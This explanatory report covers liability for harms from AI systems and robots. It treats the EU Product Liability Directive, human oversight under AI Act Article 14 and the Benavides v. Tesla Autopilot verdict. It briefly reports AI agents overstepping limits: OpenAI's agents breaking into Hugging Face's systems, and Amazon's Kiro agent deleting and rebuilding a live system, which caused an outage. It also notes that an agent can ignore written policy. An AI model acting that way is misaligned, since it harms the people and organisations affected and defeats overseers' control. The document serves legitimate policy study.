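The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. Without the change, neither directive would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December, because the old one covers only products placed on the market before then. Injured people sue under national law, which member states must bring into line with the new directive by 9 December 2026.

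Article 4 defines "product" to include software. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, this applies whether the software runs on a device or over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a robot can be liable for its defects. Article 15 prevents companies from excluding their liability by contract. Consumers thus get much of the strict liability for defective software that Nissenbaum called for.

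Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm this causes. This is the opposite of Matthias's conclusion as far as compensation is concerned.

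A maker can normally escape liability under Article 11 by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defense could help the maker of a robot that learned a dangerous behavior in its third month. But it does not apply if the defect results from software within the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates.

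Legal control requires far less than full control. A company that can update its robots after selling them controls them in the legal sense, even if nobody there can predict what a robot will do next. Selling robots that it cannot update would probably do little to reduce the company's liability, because a robot could already lack adequate limits on its learning on the day of the sale, and a court could treat that as the defect. In most cases, the right to compensation expires ten years after the product goes on the market.

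Article 11 also exempts a maker that proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product was released or while the maker still controlled it. The maker's own knowledge is irrelevant. Whether the exemption would help the robot's maker depends on how one describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that this robot would learn to roll toward people, but any expert could have noticed that nothing in its software prevented this. Recital 32 supports the second description. Article 18 also lets member states keep existing rules that deny makers this exemption and introduce new ones for specific kinds of product. The student's claim might therefore succeed in one country and fail in another.

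### Proving a defect in a complicated machine

The student still has to prove the defect, her injury, and that the defect caused the injury. If she makes a plausible case, Article 9 lets her obtain relevant evidence from the maker, though courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. Article 10 then lets her rely on several presumptions, which the maker may try to rebut.

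| What the student establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | The robot was defective |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The robot was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | The robot was defective |
| The robot was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
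| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

The last presumption matters most for learning machines. The student could show that the robot had rolled toward other people and that her own accident followed the same pattern. She would not have to find the cause among millions of numbers in a neural network. To deny the defect, the maker would have to explain the robot's behavior, so the maker has a reason to keep good records.

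The Directive also eases the problem of many hands for victims. Under Article 12, the student can recover the full amount from any one of several liable companies, and the companies can divide the cost among themselves later.

But under the Directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. Hugging Face, a company, could therefore not have used it after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The McAdams, who lost a house because of a mistake in a credit database, could not have used it either, because it does not cover purely economic loss. Such victims need another basis for a claim, often fault. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but has withdrawn it, as Medsker and Virmani note.

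### Human oversight under the AI Act

The Product Liability Directive compensates people after they have suffered harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent some of that harm by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where this is feasible, identify measures for the organization that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

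- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behavior;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 requires more than an override, because the person with the stop button must also understand the machine. But it sets no minimum time for any of these steps, and awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, as Qazi's trial with trained physicians suggested.

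Medsker and Virmani list three requirements for genuine oversight of AI agents. The overseer needs to know why the agent proposes an action, what data it used, and whether the action is reversible. She needs time to consider this before the agent acts. The system must also enforce her refusal, since an agent can ignore a written policy. They give the example of Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted and rebuilt a live system instead of fixing a defect in it, causing a 13-hour outage in December 2025. Amazon required two people to approve such changes but had never extended the rule to AI agents.

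They also warn that companies can use a required review step as a "liability shield", blaming the reviewer when the system should never have proposed the action. Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive makes this harder. The manufacturer of a defective product remains just as liable to the victim when a third party also contributed to the harm. So a defective robot's maker would owe the student the same compensation even if a remote operator had failed to brake, although the operator might still get some of the blame.

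Amendments adopted in 2026 postpone the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The delay may also affect lawsuits. Once Article 14 applies, a victim who shows that a product breached it could argue that the court should presume a defect. Until then, she has to rely on other safety rules or one of the other presumptions.

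### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot assists with driving but requires the driver's constant attention. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and crashed into a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

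Tesla could not control where McGee looked, but it could influence when he could use Autopilot. Tesla instructed drivers not to use the system on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic, but the software let them. A driver who ignored warnings to pay attention received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until he put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on that trip, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the SUV and one of the pedestrians.

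In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share came to $23.1 million. Tesla also owed Benavides's estate $19.5 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that in November the company was still urging the appeals court to vacate the verdict.

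Only part of this verdict imposes liability without fault. Punitive damages, which make up 82% of the total, are for serious wrongdoing. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law requires a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter for such damages, and that the evidence fell far short of that standard. Even the compensation involved some judgment of Tesla's choices. Florida courts may ask whether a product was as safe as ordinary consumers would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, which is close to asking whether the designers chose sensibly.

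The jury divided responsibility between Tesla and the driver, whereas in Tempe only the operator of Uber's car faced criminal charges. This division also affects who can recover damages. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing. Because Angulo was a bystander, McGee's fault did not bar his claim, but it reduced what Tesla owed him by two thirds. Under Article 13 of the EU's Directive, the manufacturer of a defective car would owe a bystander full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The manufacturer also could not rely on its warnings alone, because recital 31 treats a user's foreseeable lack of concentration as part of the use for which the product must be safe.

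### Whether makers should pay for what they cannot control

The simplest argument for liability without control is that injured people should be compensated. If a robot breaks a student's ankle, the injury is the same whether or not the engineers were careful, and the maker chose to sell the robot.

Liability also gives companies a reason to improve their control. Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots that cause 73 injuries a year, costing €1.46 million. A new sensor would prevent half of them and cost €500,000 a year. Under fault liability, a maker that already takes all the care the courts expect saves nothing by installing the sensor. Under strict liability, it saves €730,000 a year in compensation, which is €230,000 more than the sensor costs. In the Tesla appeal, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers similarly argued that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products, according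 to Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

The incentive has a limit, however. If the sensor cost €1 million a year, a company that cared only about money would leave it out and pay for the injuries. The incentive is weaker still if victims do not sue or the company could not pay a large claim. Some dangers therefore need a rule that the company must follow whatever the cost.

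Opponents argue that strict liability is unfair to careful makers. Tesla wrote in its motion that car manufacturers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber and other business groups filed in support of Tesla, adds that the jury judged a 2019 car with hindsight and that no car at the time would have prevented the crash.

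This complaint is not very persuasive against compensation in general, because a company can pay for an injury without anyone calling it guilty and can insure itself against accidents that no precaution would prevent. It is much more persuasive against punitive damages, which express blame and should depend on what the company knew and did.

The charge of hindsight is also stronger against some of the plaintiffs' proposals than against others. A car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake for hazards that do not exist, and another car may then hit it from behind. Making drivers wait longer after a strikeout would not have had this drawback, and it would only have changed a rule already in the software. Tesla had designed the strikeouts because it expected some drivers to stop paying attention. One of the plaintiffs' experts claimed that a longer wait would have saved Benavides,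 but this is less certain, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and might also have dropped his phone while driving without Autopilot.

The business groups also argue that companies will abandon safety features for fear of lawsuits. Suppose a driver-assistance system prevents 100 crashes a year that drivers would have caused, but causes 10 new ones. Drivers and their insurers would have paid for the 100, while the manufacturer pays for the 10. The manufacturer could save money by removing the system, even though that would lead to 90 more crashes a year. Customers may pay extra for a safer car, but perhaps not enough to cover the cost of the 10 crashes.

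A court can reduce this danger by calling the system defective only if another design would have avoided the 10 crashes and still prevented the 100. But then some victims of the 10 crashes would get nothing, as they would under fault liability. A compensation fund could pay them, with contributions from both manufacturers and drivers, since drivers benefit when the system prevents crashes. The fund would weaken a manufacturer's incentive to prevent crashes unless the manufacturer's contributions rose with the number of crashes its cars caused.

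The remaining objection is that payment may take the place of moral responsibility. A company can come to treat injuries as an ordinary expense, and a settlement can end a case before anyone has explained what happened. Tesla settled a case about another fatal Autopilot crash just before trial, for an undisclosed sum. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the court proceedings made McGee's 23 strikeouts public. If the robot's maker offers the student €20,000 to drop her claim, she may well accept and never learn why the robot rolled toward her. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the maker to investigate such injuries and publish its findings, whether or not it has paid.
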